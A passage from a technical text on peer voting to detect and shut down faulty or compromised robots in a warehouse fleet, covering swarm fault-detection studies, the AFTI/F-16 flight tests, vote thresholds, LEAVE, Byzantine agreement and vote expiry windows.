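Tarapore and colleagues tested the method in a simulation of 20 e-pucks, wheeled robots 7.5 centimetres across, in an arena three metres square. In each ten-minute run, one robot had a fault. They recorded the share of the run during which the swarm identified the faulty robot. The figures here are averages over the runs.

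| Fault | Four simple tasks, such as flocking | Foraging |
|---|---|---|
| Stuck wheels, or proximity sensors that return maximum or random values | 89% | 84%, averaged with the row below |
| Proximity sensors that always return zero | 55% | 84%, averaged with the row above |
| Wrong distances and directions to other robots | 32% | 1% |

The low figures arise because other robots can't detect a fault that doesn't change a robot's behaviour. Foraging robots hardly used the sensor that measures distance and direction, so breaking it barely affected how they behaved. In flocking, a robot with dead proximity sensors looked normal because its healthy neighbours moved out of its way. Similarly, a warehouse robot that cannot see obstacles could pass as healthy among other robots until it meets a person who does not step aside.

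When no robot had a fault, the swarm wrongly classified its members as faulty 1% to 3% of the time, depending on the task. In two flocking runs, it flagged healthy robots that were behaving unusually because they had wandered alone for 40 to 120 seconds before finding the flock. Robot 10 might also behave unusually on its way to a repair bay that the others never visit.

These rates are good for a diagnosis that the swarm revises every ten seconds, but far too high for a gate that latches. At 2%, a healthy robot spends 12 seconds of every ten minutes under a wrong verdict, slightly more than one voting round. If every wrong verdict set the brakes, each robot would be wrongly stopped about once every ten minutes, or somewhat less often if the errors come in long runs. Requiring abnormal behaviour to persist for longer would reduce the errors, as Tarapore and colleagues point out, but would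 also leave a dangerous robot moving for longer.

The method also relies on the target's own data more than a security system should. Each robot calculates its own rate of turn and sends it to its neighbours, and three of the six features depend on that number. A robot with a stuck wheel sends the value it calculated, but a compromised robot can send any value that makes it look normal.

Tarapore, Timmis and Christensen later tested the approach on seven real robots in *Fault Detection in a Swarm of Physical Robots* (2019), using three standard swarm tasks and several kinds of sensor and motor fault. The robots detected the faults reliably, even when the swarm changed its behaviour during a run. *Resilient robot teams* (2022), a review of the field, also credits the method with tolerating such changes. The percentages from the simulation should not be applied to this smaller group, because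 all six of a target's peers would have to vote on it to exceed the simulation's mark of five.

*Discovering Antagonists in Networks of Systems* (2025) studies robots that misbehave on purpose. As the robots spread out over an area, a neural network estimates how likely each robot's motion is, given the swarm's positions. A separate rule then labels the robot normal or antagonistic. The paper includes hardware experiments and introduces more advanced hostile strategies, which exposed weaknesses in an earlier version of the detector. Any detection rate against attackers therefore calls for caution, because attackers can adapt once they know what the detector looks for.

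### When five votes carry the evidence of one

A threshold of five votes helps only to the extent that the five robots are wrong at different times, and identical robots will often be wrong together. Low sun through a skylight can blind the same model of camera on every robot. An update can give them all an outdated floor plan that shows the aisle robot 10 has just entered as still closed to robots. Robots standing side by side may all mistake the same reflection for a robot.

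Suppose five peers watch robot 10, and each votes against a misbehaving robot 90% of the time and against a healthy one 10% of the time. Suppose also that robot 10 really is misbehaving in one of every 1,000 such episodes, so the odds before any vote are 1 to 999. Five votes change the odds as follows:

odds after five votes = (1 / 999) × P(five votes | misbehaving) / P(five votes | healthy)

If the five make their errors independently, the fraction on the right is 0.9⁵ / 0.1⁵, or about 59,000. The odds become 59 to 1, so robot 10 is almost certainly at fault. But if the five always vote alike because they rely on the same map, the fraction is only 0.9 / 0.1 = 9, the same as for a single vote.

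Real fleets lie in between. Suppose glare makes all five peers vote at the same time in 2% of episodes, while their other errors are independent and each peer's overall error rates stay the same.

| How the five peers make errors | Chance that all five accuse a healthy robot 10 | Chance that robot 10 is at fault after five votes |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 0.001% | 98% |
| Together in 2% of episodes, otherwise independently | 2% | 3% |
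| Always together | 10% | 0.9% |

The small amount of shared error in the middle row removes nearly all the benefit of having five voters. A manufacturer that tested the robots one at a time would miss it, because each robot has a false-positive rate of 10% in all three rows. To detect it, the manufacturer has to put several robots in front of the same scene and record how often they are wrong together.

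Some detection methods create shared error. In the 2017 simulation, the robots pooled their measurements before voting, which reduced the noise in each measurement but meant that the votes no longer came from separate observations. Treating rare behaviour as faulty is also risky, because if a bad update affects 15 robots out of 20, the five healthy ones may look abnormal. *Resilient robot teams* describes a check in which a robot that notices a change asks the others whether they have experienced it too, and infers a fault if they haven't. This is a sensible way to tell a broken sensor from a change in the surroundings, but a defect shared by every robot would be mistaken for such a change.

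A fleet owner can reduce shared error by mixing sensors and viewpoints. A laser scan from one end of the aisle and a camera image from the other are much stronger evidence together than two camera images from the same spot. The reason field in each vote should name the sensor and the direction of view, so that a reviewer can tell whether one patch of glare caused five votes. Mixing software also helps, but less than an owner might hope, because separately written programs can still fail on the same difficult inputs.

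### The AFTI/F-16 flight tests

Redundant computers have flagged one another as faulty in practice. The AFTI/F-16 was an experimental fighter aircraft that NASA, the US Air Force and the US Navy used to test digital flight control. Its airframe was unstable in pitch, so it needed a working control system at all times. Three identical computers, called channels, exchanged data and compared their results, and a large enough difference counted as a failure. Each channel ran a program cycle of about 16 milliseconds on its own unsynchronized clock, so at any moment the channels could be working on slightly different sensor readings.

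*Development and Flight Test Experiences With a Flight-Crucial Digital Control System* (Mackall, 1988) describes flight 44, in which the pilot was holding full rudder pedal at 170 knots, the speed below which the software removed pedal commands. Sensor noise and the difference in timing made the channels' airspeed readings differ by 3 knots, so each channel let through a different amount of the pedal command. Each channel then used that amount as the starting value of an integrator, a calculation that adds up its input over time. The channels' commands to the canards, small control surfaces near the front of the aircraft, drifted apart, and each channel declared the other two failed.

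No hardware had failed. The aircraft should then have switched to an analogue backup, but the designers had assumed that two failures would never happen at once, so the software didn't provide for them. The pilot could not reset the system and landed safely on a single channel. Each channel had flagged both of the others as faulty, so a rule that shut down any channel with two votes against it would have shut down all three.

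Failure indications in single channels had given warning on three earlier occasions, and the programme had accepted the possibility of multiple failures as an allowable risk. Engineers had tested the same control modes on the ground for months, but without controlling sensor noise or timing differences. Mackall explains that testing the hardware alone would have missed such a flaw because the software declared the failure, and testing the software alone would have missed it because the software matched its specification. The specification covered broken components but not false reports of failure.

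Flight 44 was the worst case of a recurring problem. *Experience With Synchronous and Asynchronous Digital Control Systems* (Regenie, Chacon and Lock, 1986) reports nine in-flight failures of the control system in 177.2 hours and attributes seven of them, about one every 25 hours, to timing differences between the channels. NASA's F-8 test aircraft, whose three computers ran in step, had no false failures in about 1,750 hours except hardware-related ones.

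Separate clocks were only part of the explanation. The F-8 also carried an experimental backup system whose channels were not synchronised, and that system caused no trouble in ground or flight tests. It was much simpler, and its channels did not exchange data. Regenie and colleagues concluded that complexity was a major factor and that synchronisation alone does not determine reliability.

Mackall's remedy was to compare only "congruent" data, meaning that every channel works from the same sensor values. To fix an earlier fault, in which the three channels had followed different paths through the program, engineers made them vote on which path to take. The new software passed its tests, but the fault came back when engineers next tried to reproduce it in flight. The channels were voting correctly, but because of a coding error each still used its own unvoted choice. An actuator gate could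 fail in the same way if it counted the votes correctly but left the brakes connected to an older signal.

### From three channels to a fleet

The timing problem is larger among robots because they move between measurements. Suppose robot 3 measures robot 10's position and compares it with a position report that is a quarter of a second old. If robot 10 is moving at 8 metres per second, the two positions will differ by 2 metres even if neither robot is faulty or compromised. Robot 3 can avoid this error by comparing values from the same instant, or by calculating how far robot 10 should have moved in the meantime. It could instead accept larger differences, as unsynchronised aircraft systems have to, but then a compromised robot could misreport its position by the same margin without being caught.

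Disagreement is also weaker evidence of a fault in a fleet than in an aircraft. Aircraft channels do the same calculation on nearly the same data, so a large difference between them is suspicious. Robots 3 and 10 have different jobs and see different parts of the building, so they will often disagree for good reasons. *Fault Detection and Diagnosis in Multi-Robot Systems*, a survey, adds that each robot in a swarm has little computing power and only local information. A robot therefore has to judge its peers with less information than a flight computer had, and some of those peers may deliberately accuse it falsely.

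Nine peers in different places can provide more independent evidence than two computers connected to similar sensors, and one robot with a bad detector cannot reach five votes alone. But a shared software fault could make all ten robots vote against one another until the whole warehouse stops. Before the votes control any brakes, the operator should run the whole fleet together with deliberately offset clocks and noisy sensors, and count how many healthy robots it votes to shut down.

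## How many votes should a shutdown need?

The gate on robot 10 has a threshold of five votes, a majority of the nine voters. The right threshold, which may not be a majority, depends on how many voters an attacker may control, how many honest peers can see the target, how often those peers make mistakes, and which kind of mistake does more harm.

### The lowest and highest workable thresholds

Call the threshold t. Suppose that f of the eligible voters are compromised and that h honest peers can observe the target. Assume for now that honest peers never make mistakes. The coalition can cast f votes against a healthy robot whenever it likes, so a shutdown must take at least one vote more:

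t ≥ f + 1

If the target is dangerous, the coalition can protect it by staying silent. The honest observers must then be able to reach the threshold without help:

t ≤ h

If two of robot 10's nine peers are compromised and the other seven are all in view, any threshold from 3 to 7 votes meets both conditions.

Honest peers do make mistakes, though. Let e be the largest number of them that the operator expects to accuse a healthy robot at the same time, and m the largest number that may miss a dangerous one. Mistaken votes add to those of the coalition, and missing votes weaken the honest side:

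f + e + 1 ≤ t ≤ h − m

Allowing for one mistake of each kind narrows the range to 4 to 6 votes. Allowing for two of each leaves only 5, and no threshold works with three of each.

If every honest voter can see the target, then h = n − f, where n is the number of voters, and a workable threshold exists only if

n ≥ 2f + e + m + 1

Tolerating an honest mistake requires one extra voter, but tolerating a compromised robot requires two, because it can vote to shut down a robot that is working properly and withhold its vote against one that is misbehaving. If the detectors are perfect, the vote works as long as a majority of voters are honest. A group of nine could then tolerate four compromised members, but only with a threshold of exactly five votes.

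In practice h is often much smaller than the number of honest voters, because shelves block the view. A compromised robot can invent a sighting from the other end of the building. If only two honest peers can see robot 10 and two other voters are compromised, t would have to be at least 3 and at most 2, so no threshold works. The fleet then needs more observers or another way to stop the robot.

Nobody can measure f in advance, so the operator has to assume a value, which should reflect how an attacker would get in. Stealing one robot's key compromises one voter, but stealing the password for software updates may compromise all ten robots, and no threshold protects against that.

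### Ten robots, two of them compromised

The limits e and m are fixed counts of mistakes, but real mistakes occur with some probability. Suppose each of the seven honest peers independently votes against a misbehaving robot with probability 0.9 and against a healthy one with probability 0.02.

The worst case for a healthy robot 10 is that both compromised voters accuse it. The gate then stops it if at least t − 2 of the seven honest peers make the same mistake:

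P(false shutdown) = Σ (from i = t − 2 to 7) C(7, i) × 0.02ⁱ × 0.98⁷⁻ⁱ

where C(7, i) is again the number of ways to pick i peers out of seven. At t = 3 a single honest mistake is enough, so the probability is 1 − 0.98⁷, or 13%.

If robot 10 is dangerous, the worst case is that both compromised voters stay silent. The shutdown fails if fewer than t of the seven honest peers vote:

P(missed shutdown) = Σ (from i = 0 to t − 1) C(7, i) × 0.9ⁱ × 0.1⁷⁻ⁱ

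| Threshold | False shutdown of a healthy robot | Missed shutdown of a dangerous robot |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 0.0006% |
| 3 | 13% | 0.02% |
| 4 | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| 5 | 0.03% | 2.6% |
| 6 | 0.0005% | 15% |
| 7 | under 0.00001% | 52% |

Thresholds of 3 and 7 are both within the basic limits, but neither works well. At 3, more than one in eight attacks on a healthy robot succeed. At 7, a dangerous robot keeps driving more than half the time, because the shutdown fails if even one honest peer misses the danger.

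The coalition causes most of its harm at low thresholds. If all nine voters were honest, a threshold of 3 would stop a healthy robot in only 0.06% of episodes. Two compromised voters raise that to 13%. An operator who tests a fleet only with honest robots could therefore mistake an unsafe threshold for a very safe one.

Visibility matters just as much at high thresholds. If a shelf hides robot 10 from two of the seven honest peers, the chance of a missed shutdown rises from 2.6% to 41% at t = 5, and from 0.3% to 8% at t = 4. All these figures hold only if the robots make errors independently. Shared errors would make false shutdowns far more common.

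### When one error costs more than the other

Whether four or five is better depends on what each error costs. Let F(t) and M(t) be the probabilities of a false and a missed shutdown from the table. The expected loss is

L(t) = a × F(t) + b × M(t)

Here a is the loss from one false shutdown multiplied by the number of episodes in which the coalition attacks a healthy robot. b is the loss from one missed shutdown multiplied by the number of episodes with a dangerous robot.

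Raising the threshold from four to five lowers F by 0.76 percentage points and raises M by 2.3 points, so five is better only if a is more than about three times b. Going from three to four lowers F by 12.4 points and raises M by only 0.26 points, so three is better only if b is more than about 49 times a. Otherwise, four is best. A threshold of six would make sense only if a were more than 480 times b.

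Dangerous robots are rare, which favours higher thresholds. Suppose again that one episode in 1,000 involves a dangerous robot, and that the coalition attacks in all the others. If a missed shutdown does 100 times as much harm as a false one, a is about ten times b, and the warehouse should keep its threshold of five. If it does 1,000 times as much harm, perhaps because people work in the aisles, a and b are about equal and a threshold of four is better. The better threshold changes from five to four when a missed shutdown does about 330 times as much harm as a false one.

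The assumption of constant attacks is pessimistic, because an operator who inspects every stopped robot would soon notice the pattern. Fewer attacks would cause fewer false shutdowns and favour a lower threshold. A false shutdown does more harm when the target is a drone in flight, which is a reason to require more votes in a drone fleet than in a fleet of wheeled robots.

### Fixed numbers and shares

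The operator can set the threshold as a fixed number of votes or as a share of some group. Zakir and colleagues call these absolute and relative thresholds. The group can be all members, the members present, or those who vote. In a fleet of ten with every peer in view, most of these rules require the same five votes, but the numbers differ when the fleet grows or spreads out. The table gives the number of votes each rule requires against one target.

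| Rule | 9 peers, all in view | 9 peers, 3 in view | 100 peers, 9 in view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed number of five | 5 | 5, out of reach for the observers | 5 |
| More than half of all peers | 5 | 5, out of reach for the observers | 51, out of reach for the observers |
| More than half of the peers in view | 5 | 2 | 5 |
| More than half of those voting | 1, if nobody else votes | 1, if nobody else votes | 1, if nobody else votes |

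A fixed number of votes is the easiest threshold for a gate to apply, and it shows directly how large a coalition the fleet can withstand. Jormakka and Jormakka use one for people rather than robots in *Revocation of User Certificates in a Military Ad Hoc Network*. Any user can send a "Doubt" message about another user's certificate. Each device keeps a trust level for every certificate and lowers it by one for each new doubter. The device stops trusting the certificate when the level reaches zero, which they expect to take two to five doubters. They argue that an attacker would need too much luck to persuade enough users if the number is "sufficiently large", but they do not calculate how large that is. They also want the network to act when only one user knows of a stolen key, which is a reason to keep the number small.

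Groups in that network have up to about 60 users, so five doubters are less than a tenth of a full group. A fixed threshold of five has the same weakness when a robot fleet grows. If nine honest peers each accuse a healthy robot with probability 0.02, five false votes coincide about once in 2.7 million episodes. With 100 such peers in view, they coincide in 5% of episodes, even without an attacker. A fixed threshold can also become too high when robots leave for repair, since four remaining peers cannot cast five votes.

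A threshold set as a share of all members adjusts to the size of the fleet, but it counts every absent robot as a vote to keep the target running. Robots that are charging, switched off or in another aisle raise the number of votes needed even though they cannot vote. The rule suits a small group that stays together, though in a large warehouse it would almost never shut a robot down. It also depends on the membership list, which attackers can shrink by removing honest members one at a time.

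Setting the threshold as a share of the peers present avoids the problem of absent robots, but it lets two compromised robots win a vote when only one honest peer is nearby. *Secure Vehicular Communication Systems* notes that, among cars, attackers can form a local majority even when they are rare overall. Suppose 10 of 100 peers are compromised and those near the target are a random sample. Attackers would be in the majority in about one in 39 encounters with three peers in view, and about one in 2,800 with nine. Real attackers would do better than chance, because they can follow the target and wait until it is in a quiet aisle.

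A vote also requires a way to determine which robots are present. If the gate relies on the positions that robots report, compromised robots can falsely report that they are nearby. Reports of extra robots would also inflate the count and protect a dangerous target.

A threshold set as a share of the votes cast only works if robots can also vote to keep a robot running. If they can only send accusations, every vote is in favour of shutdown. In the 2026 swarm experiment, a list of suspects that leaves a robot out counts as a vote to keep it. Zakir and colleagues note that when turnout is low, a rule of this kind can remove a robot with the support of only a small fraction of the swarm. Their rule guards against this by requiring five votes as well as half the lists.

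They describe a similar problem with the quorum, the number of robots that must report a suspect before a vote begins. If it is too high, many justified proposals fail because too few robots take part. If it is too low, compromised robots can keep calling votes and work together to remove honest ones.

It is sensible for shutdowns, too, to require both a minimum number of votes and a share of the peers in view. The minimum should be at least f + e + 1, however many peers are in view, and the share can raise the requirement when there are many. With three peers in view, the warehouse could then not stop robot 10 by vote. That is a real loss, but without the minimum, any two robots in an otherwise empty aisle could stop a third.

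### LEAVE

The best-documented scheme that sets its voting threshold as a share of those present is LEAVE (Local Eviction of Attackers by Voting Evaluators), by Raya and colleagues. It lets cars temporarily ignore a misbehaving neighbour but does not bring that car to a stop.

Each car first checks messages on its own. In one example, a stopped car warns others of an accident, and attackers exaggerate the distance to it so that drivers brake too late. The detector compares the distances that different cars report. In a test with 100 cars and distances exaggerated by 30%, it could detect that an attack was under way when attackers made up anywhere from 5% to 91% of the cars. Unlike the vote that follows, the detector did not need an honest majority, because it checked only for exaggeration, regardless of which side had more cars.

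A car that detects an attacker broadcasts a signed warning. Every car that receives warnings adds them up for itself and calculates what the paper calls an eviction quotient for the suspect j:

Qⱼ = (1 / Pⱼ) × Σ wᵢ, summed over every car i that has accused j

wᵢ = 1 − Aᵢ / Pᵢ

Pⱼ is the number of the suspect's neighbours that the calculating car has encountered, and Pᵢ is the same number for the accuser. Aᵢ is the number of cars that have accused the accuser. An accuser that no car has accused has a weight of 1, and one that half its neighbours have accused has a weight of 0.5. If Qⱼ exceeds a limit, typically 0.5, the calculating car ignores the suspect's messages.

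The car doing the calculation counts only neighbours within radio range of both itself and the suspect. Those neighbours can hear the suspect and deliver an accusation to the car, so distant cars that can do neither do not dilute the result.

If five of robot 10's nine neighbours accused it and all five had clean records, the quotient would be 5/9, or 0.56, which is enough to remove it from the group. If two of those accusers had each been accused by three robots, both would drop to a weight of two thirds. The quotient would then be 4.33/9, or 0.48, and robot 10 would stay.

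Raya and colleagues worked out how many attackers it takes to evict an honest car. If a fraction x of the neighbours are attackers who accuse every honest car, and the honest cars accuse nobody, the quotient against an honest car is x, so attackers must make up more than half the neighbourhood to evict it. If the honest cars also accuse every attacker, the attackers' votes lose weight and the quotient falls to x², so attackers must make up about 71% of the neighbourhood.

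The discount also works against honest cars, a case that their analysis leaves out. If the attackers accuse every honest car, each honest vote has a weight of 1 − x. When all the honest cars accuse an attacker, the quotient is (1 − x)², which exceeds 0.5 only if x is below about 29%. Three compromised voters out of nine could therefore protect a dangerous robot even if the other six all accused it, because the quotient would be 0.44. A plain count would give six votes out of nine, a clear majority. The discount thus protects a fleet against false exclusion but takes away some of its ability to remove real attackers, which is usually a poor trade-off for shutdowns near people.

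Once a car has decided to ignore the suspect, it broadcasts a "disregard" message signed by several accusers, so that cars that have never met the suspect can ignore it from the start. Raya and colleagues simulated city, freeway and mixed traffic with one attacker, using 50 runs for each result, and measured the share of cars that had received enough warnings before the attacker's first message reached them. The share was low in very sparse traffic, because cars rarely met anyone who could warn them. It levelled off at 80% to 90% as city and mixed traffic became denser. At high densities, the remaining cars started ignoring the attacker in less than two seconds, which is fast enough to be useful because two cars that pass each other at 100 km/h are in contact for about 11 seconds.

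Requiring more than four signatures in a disregard message made little difference to the results. Moore and colleagues treated four votes as sufficient in their 2008 comparison, but noted that a roaming group of attackers larger than this fixed threshold could eject any car it met. They did not simulate this case because the outcome was obvious. Raya and colleagues advised cars to compare several disregard messages and to check that the signatures together came from a majority of the neighbourhood.

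The 2007 simulations also assumed, optimistically, that every car recognised the attacker as soon as it came within radio range. Moore and colleagues varied that distance and measured how long an average car was exposed to an attacker it was not yet ignoring. Without any exclusion, the exposure was 29.8 seconds.

| Distance at which cars can detect the attacker | Average exposure with LEAVE |
|---|---|
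| 300 metres, the full radio range | 2.9 seconds |
| 200 metres | 11.4 seconds |
| 100 metres | more than 25 seconds |

Geometry may explain much of the delay. If cars were evenly spread, a detector that works up to 200 metres would cover (200/300)², or 44%, of the area within the 300-metre radio range. One that works up to 100 metres would cover 11%. In both cases, fewer cars could accuse at once than the half that LEAVE requires, so votes would have to build up as cars moved past. If the warehouse sets its threshold as a share of the robots present, it should therefore count only those that can see the target, not all those within radio range.

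LEAVE tolerated false-positive rates of up to 10% per minute of contact without problems, as long as the errors were independent. Attackers who made up 10% of the cars and voted without coordination achieved nothing. Denser traffic lengthened the exposure, which was surprising because it had helped in the 2007 simulations. The 2008 test used ten attackers and a detection distance of 200 metres, so extra cars added more to the number of votes required than to the number of cars close enough to cast them. This may explain the longer exposure, but the comparison did not test it.

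### When two thirds of the robots must be honest

A gate needs only a simple majority of the group to be honest, but fault-tolerant computing often requires more than two thirds. The stricter requirement applies when all the robots must reach the same decision, for example on who is still a member.

Suppose each robot keeps its own membership list, and compromised robot 6 tells some robots that robot 10 is no longer a member and others that it still is. Some would then count robot 10's votes and others would reject them. Byzantine agreement protocols prevent such splits. *Secure Agreement Protocols* (Reiter, 1994) describes one built into Rampart, a toolkit for computer services that keep working after an attacker takes over some of the servers.

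In the simplest form of the protocol, the sender sends a message to every member. Each member signs the first version it receives, returns the signature and refuses to sign any other. Once the sender has signatures from about two thirds of the group, it sends them to the members, who then accept the message. In a group of ten with at most three compromised members, the sender needs seven signatures.

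Any two sets of seven robots out of ten have at least four robots in common. At most three of those are compromised, so at least one is honest, and an honest robot signs only one version. Robot 6 therefore cannot collect seven signatures for each of two contradictory messages. If only six signatures were required, it could, because two sets of six may have only two robots in common, and both may be compromised. If eight were required, three compromised robots could block every message by staying silent.

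In general, if q is the number of signatures and n now includes every member of the group, the two conditions are

2q − n > f and q ≤ n − f

Both conditions can hold only if fewer than a third of the members are compromised (n > 3f, for f compromised members out of n). *A secure group membership protocol* (Reiter, 1996) also counts members that have broken down towards this limit, so a robot with a dead radio uses up as much of the safety margin as a hijacked one.

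The group needs two-thirds to agree on a removal, but far fewer members can be enough to trigger one. Rampart guarantees that the group will eventually remove a member once honest members making up more than a third of the group request it, which means four in a group of ten. Members can also block new admissions while a removal is pending, so that newcomers don't reduce the requesters' share of the group.

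Rampart makes no assumption about how long messages take, so it cannot distinguish a dead server from a slow connection. It removes members that do not respond, and may therefore remove honest ones. Wrongly excluding a server is tolerable because it can apply to rejoin. Cutting power to a robot's motors every time a steel shelf blocked its radio signal would be much more disruptive. If every message were certain to arrive within a known time, signatures would allow agreement with fewer honest robots, but a warehouse radio link cannot guarantee this.

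Kuptsov, Garcia Morchon and colleagues, in *Distributed Trust Management and Revocation*, apply the same one-third limit to accusations among neighbouring network nodes. Before joining, a node must give its neighbours partial votes against itself. If enough neighbours later reveal their partial votes, these combine into a single vote that isolates the node from the whole network. A group of 3f + 1 neighbours withstands f faulty ones if the detectors are perfect. If the detectors sometimes accuse healthy nodes, the guarantee holds only with a probability given by the same binomial distribution as the warehouse figures.

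The gate on robot 10 doesn't need a two-thirds majority, because it alone counts the votes and controls the brakes. No other counter can reach a different result, and the order in which votes arrive doesn't matter. If the detectors are perfect, the vote is still correct with four of the nine voters compromised, whereas a group of ten that has to agree on its membership can tolerate only three compromised members.

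After robot 10 is shut down, it should lose its vote on the other nine gates. If the robots decide this among themselves, they need an agreement protocol, which requires a two-thirds majority. In a warehouse, the operator can avoid that by sending every gate a signed and numbered list of voters. A gate that has not yet received the new list will still accept votes from robot 10, so the threshold should allow for one more compromised voter until every gate has confirmed the change.

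## How long should a vote stay valid?

Robots 1, 3, 4, 7 and 8 accused robot 10 within a few moments of one another, which is good evidence that something was wrong. The same five votes spread over five months would more likely be five unrelated mistakes. A gate can distinguish these cases only if old votes expire.

### Votes that never expired

*Random Key Predistribution Schemes for Sensor Networks* (Chan, Perrig and Song, 2003) describes a scheme with preloaded votes and no voting window. Each vote was a secret key that a node broadcast and the other voters checked against a stored value. Anyone who overheard the key could broadcast it again, so the voters kept a record of the votes they had heard and ignored repeats. This record also made every vote permanent.

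Chan and colleagues described in 2005 how mistaken votes that never expire can accumulate until the network removes a healthy node. Suppose such a node attracts one mistaken vote a month on average, and the threshold is three. The network would then remove it within about three months, even though no attacker was involved and nothing was broken. Raising the threshold to five would postpone the removal by about two months. Requiring nodes to be nearly certain before they vote would reduce mistakes, but it would also slow their reaction to real attackers, and speed was the main reason for voting locally.

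### Revocation sessions

To fix this, they divided the voting into numbered sessions and counted each vote only in its own session. The scheme relies on secret sharing, which splits a secret into pieces so that a set number of pieces reveals it and any smaller number reveals nothing. With a threshold of three, each vote is a point on a secret parabola, and any three votes are enough to reconstruct the curve because three points determine a parabola.

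Before deployment, the network's owner generates a random curve for every target and session, and gives each possible voter one point on it. A network of 10,000 nodes with six sessions per target needs 60,000 curves. The owner encrypts each point and stores the decryption key on the target. The target must give the voter this key when the two set up a link. If the target refuses, the voter drops the link. A captured node can therefore vote only against its actual neighbours.

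A session has four steps:

1. A node that detects misbehaviour broadcasts its point for the current session. The message travels four to six hops, which is usually enough to cover the target's neighbourhood.
2. Each neighbour starts a timer when it receives the first vote. If it has detected the misbehaviour too, it adds its own vote. It checks and records all further votes until the timer runs out.
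3. Each neighbour then counts the votes. If there are enough, it reconstructs the curve and broadcasts a hash of it to the whole network. Every node that shares a key with the target can check this hash against a stored value, and then deletes the key.
4. If there are too few votes, the session has failed. The neighbours notify the base station, erase the votes and ask the target for the decryption keys for the next session.

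A session must last more than twice as long as the slowest local broadcast, because neighbours may start their timers up to one broadcast time apart and a vote may take another broadcast time to arrive. Even then, a vote can come too late. Suppose the threshold is five, and two nodes have each recorded the same three votes when both detect the misbehaviour at the last moment. Each adds its own vote and counts four, so the session fails although five nodes have voted. A node that detects misbehaviour therefore votes in the current session and again at the start of the next one.

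Chan and colleagues proposed five requirements for any scheme of this type and proved that the protocol meets them all. In the table, t is the threshold.

| Property | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Completeness | If at least t honest neighbours detect a compromised node, the whole network removes it permanently. |
| Soundness | The network removes a node only if at least t nodes have agreed. |
| Bounded time | The decision and the removal finish within a fixed time after the first vote. |
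| Unitary revocation | If one part of the network removes a node, the rest does so within the time a message needs to cross the network. |
| Resistance to revocation attacks | The number of healthy nodes that attackers can remove is at most a fixed multiple of the number of nodes they have compromised. |

Soundness still allows t compromised neighbours to remove a healthy node, because they can meet the requirement by themselves. The last property limits this damage. If each node has at most d neighbours, c compromised nodes have at most c × d votes. Each removal uses t of those votes, so they can remove at most c × d / t healthy nodes. With 60 neighbours and a threshold of five, the limit is still 12 healthy nodes for each compromised one.

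The proofs assume that the sensors never move, that all of a target's neighbours can observe the misbehaviour, and that attackers cannot jam or significantly delay messages between honest nodes. None of these assumptions holds in the warehouse, where robots drive around, shelves block their view and anyone can bring in a jammer. Chan and colleagues defended the jamming assumption by arguing that no revocation scheme can work if an attacker can keep messages from reaching part of the network. A shutdown depends less on message delivery, because the votes only have to reach one gate.

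Sessions also make a new attack possible. Each node stores fewer than ten sessions per target, and a compromised node can start one after another without support from other nodes. Once the sessions run out, no node can vote against the target, so its neighbours stop communicating with it until the base station sends new sessions. A single accuser could therefore exclude a healthy node, whatever the threshold.

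The proposed defence is for neighbours to report an accuser whose sessions repeatedly fail, so that the base station can remove it. Attackers could take turns to avoid attention, but there are more sessions than the number of votes needed to remove a node. If each attacker starts only one session, using them all up takes enough attackers to vote the target out anyway. This argument works only if the base station acts after a single failed session, which would also remove honest nodes for one mistake. If it allows two failures per node, three compromised nodes can use up six sessions, even though they are too few to reach a threshold of five.

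The warehouse avoids the problem because its robots can produce as many authenticated votes as they need. Fixed periods are useful when many machines must reach the same result, as in the swarm of Zakir and colleagues, where a vote lasts for five blocks of the shared ledger. The gate on robot 10 counts alone, so it can use a sliding window instead of waiting for a session to end. Whenever a vote arrives, the gate counts the voters whose latest votes are still valid, and it brakes the robot as soon as there are five.

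### The shortest workable window

Suppose the gate accepts a vote for a time W after the moment stamped on it. The first vote must still be valid when the last one needed arrives, so

W > D + L + C

where D is the time between the first and the last of the detections needed, L is the longest message delay, and C is the largest difference between a voter's clock and the gate's. If the fifth peer detects robot 10 four seconds after the first, messages take up to half a second and the clocks differ by up to a tenth of a second, W must be more than 4.6 seconds. With a shorter window, the first vote would expire before the fifth arrived, and robot 10 could keep driving even though five peers had correctly accused it.

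D is the hardest of the three to predict. Five robots may see the target within a second at a busy crossing, but it may take a minute for five to pass in a quiet aisle. The operator can stage faults during trial runs, record when each peer detects them and choose a window that covers nearly all the cases. A robot that still has the target in view can also renew its vote before it expires, so the window only has to be long enough to count the votes of robots that have driven on.

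### The longest workable window

The window must also be short enough that mistaken votes rarely coincide. Suppose each of n peers wrongly accuses a given healthy robot at a rate r, independently of the others. Mistaken votes then arrive at a rate of n × r. One of them triggers a shutdown if t − 1 of the other peers have also made a mistake within the last W:

rate of false shutdowns ≈ n × r × C(n − 1, t − 1) × (r × W)ᵗ⁻¹

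Here C(n − 1, t − 1) is the number of ways to choose those other peers, and the approximation holds when r × W is small. If each of robot 10's nine peers makes one such mistake per 720 hours (30 days), the false shutdown rate with a one-hour window and a threshold of three is 9/720 × 28 × (1/720)² per hour. That is about one false shutdown in 1.5 million hours, or 170 years. For other windows, the table gives the average time before one healthy robot is falsely shut down.

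| Window | Threshold of three | Threshold of five |
|---|---|---|
| One hour | 170 years | 35 million years |
| Eight hours | 3 years | 9,000 years |
| Votes never expire | 11 days | 22 days |

Raising the threshold from three votes to five only doubles the time before a false shutdown if votes never expire, but if they do expire, each extra vote required multiplies that time. This is because one more mistaken vote has to fall within the same short period. An operator who accepted one false shutdown per robot in ten years could keep the threshold at three and let votes last for about four hours.

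A window of a few seconds can make up for poor detectors. If each peer made a mistake every hour instead of every 30 days, five mistaken votes would accumulate in about an hour with a one-hour window, but would take about 3,000 years with a ten-second window.

These figures assume independent errors. A shared error, such as an outdated floor plan, can trigger several votes in the same second, and no window is short enough to separate them. A short window helps when a shared cause affects the robots one after another. For example, low sun may blind robot 3 at 2:00 and robot 7 at 2:20 as the patch of light moves across the floor. A one-hour window would count the two votes together, but a ten-second window would not.

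Expiry also does little to protect against compromised robots, because they can renew their votes. If two of them always keep their votes in place, a threshold of five requires only three mistaken votes from the seven honest peers. With one mistake per peer every 720 hours and a one-hour window, the average time to a false shutdown drops from 35 million years to about 400 years.

With good detectors, a vote lifetime of about five seconds to several hours could work in the warehouse. The operator should stay near the lower end, perhaps at ten seconds, because an old vote may describe a situation that no longer exists. For example, Robot 10 may have been in the wrong aisle an hour ago because someone sent it there to clear a fallen crate.

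### Decision time and distance

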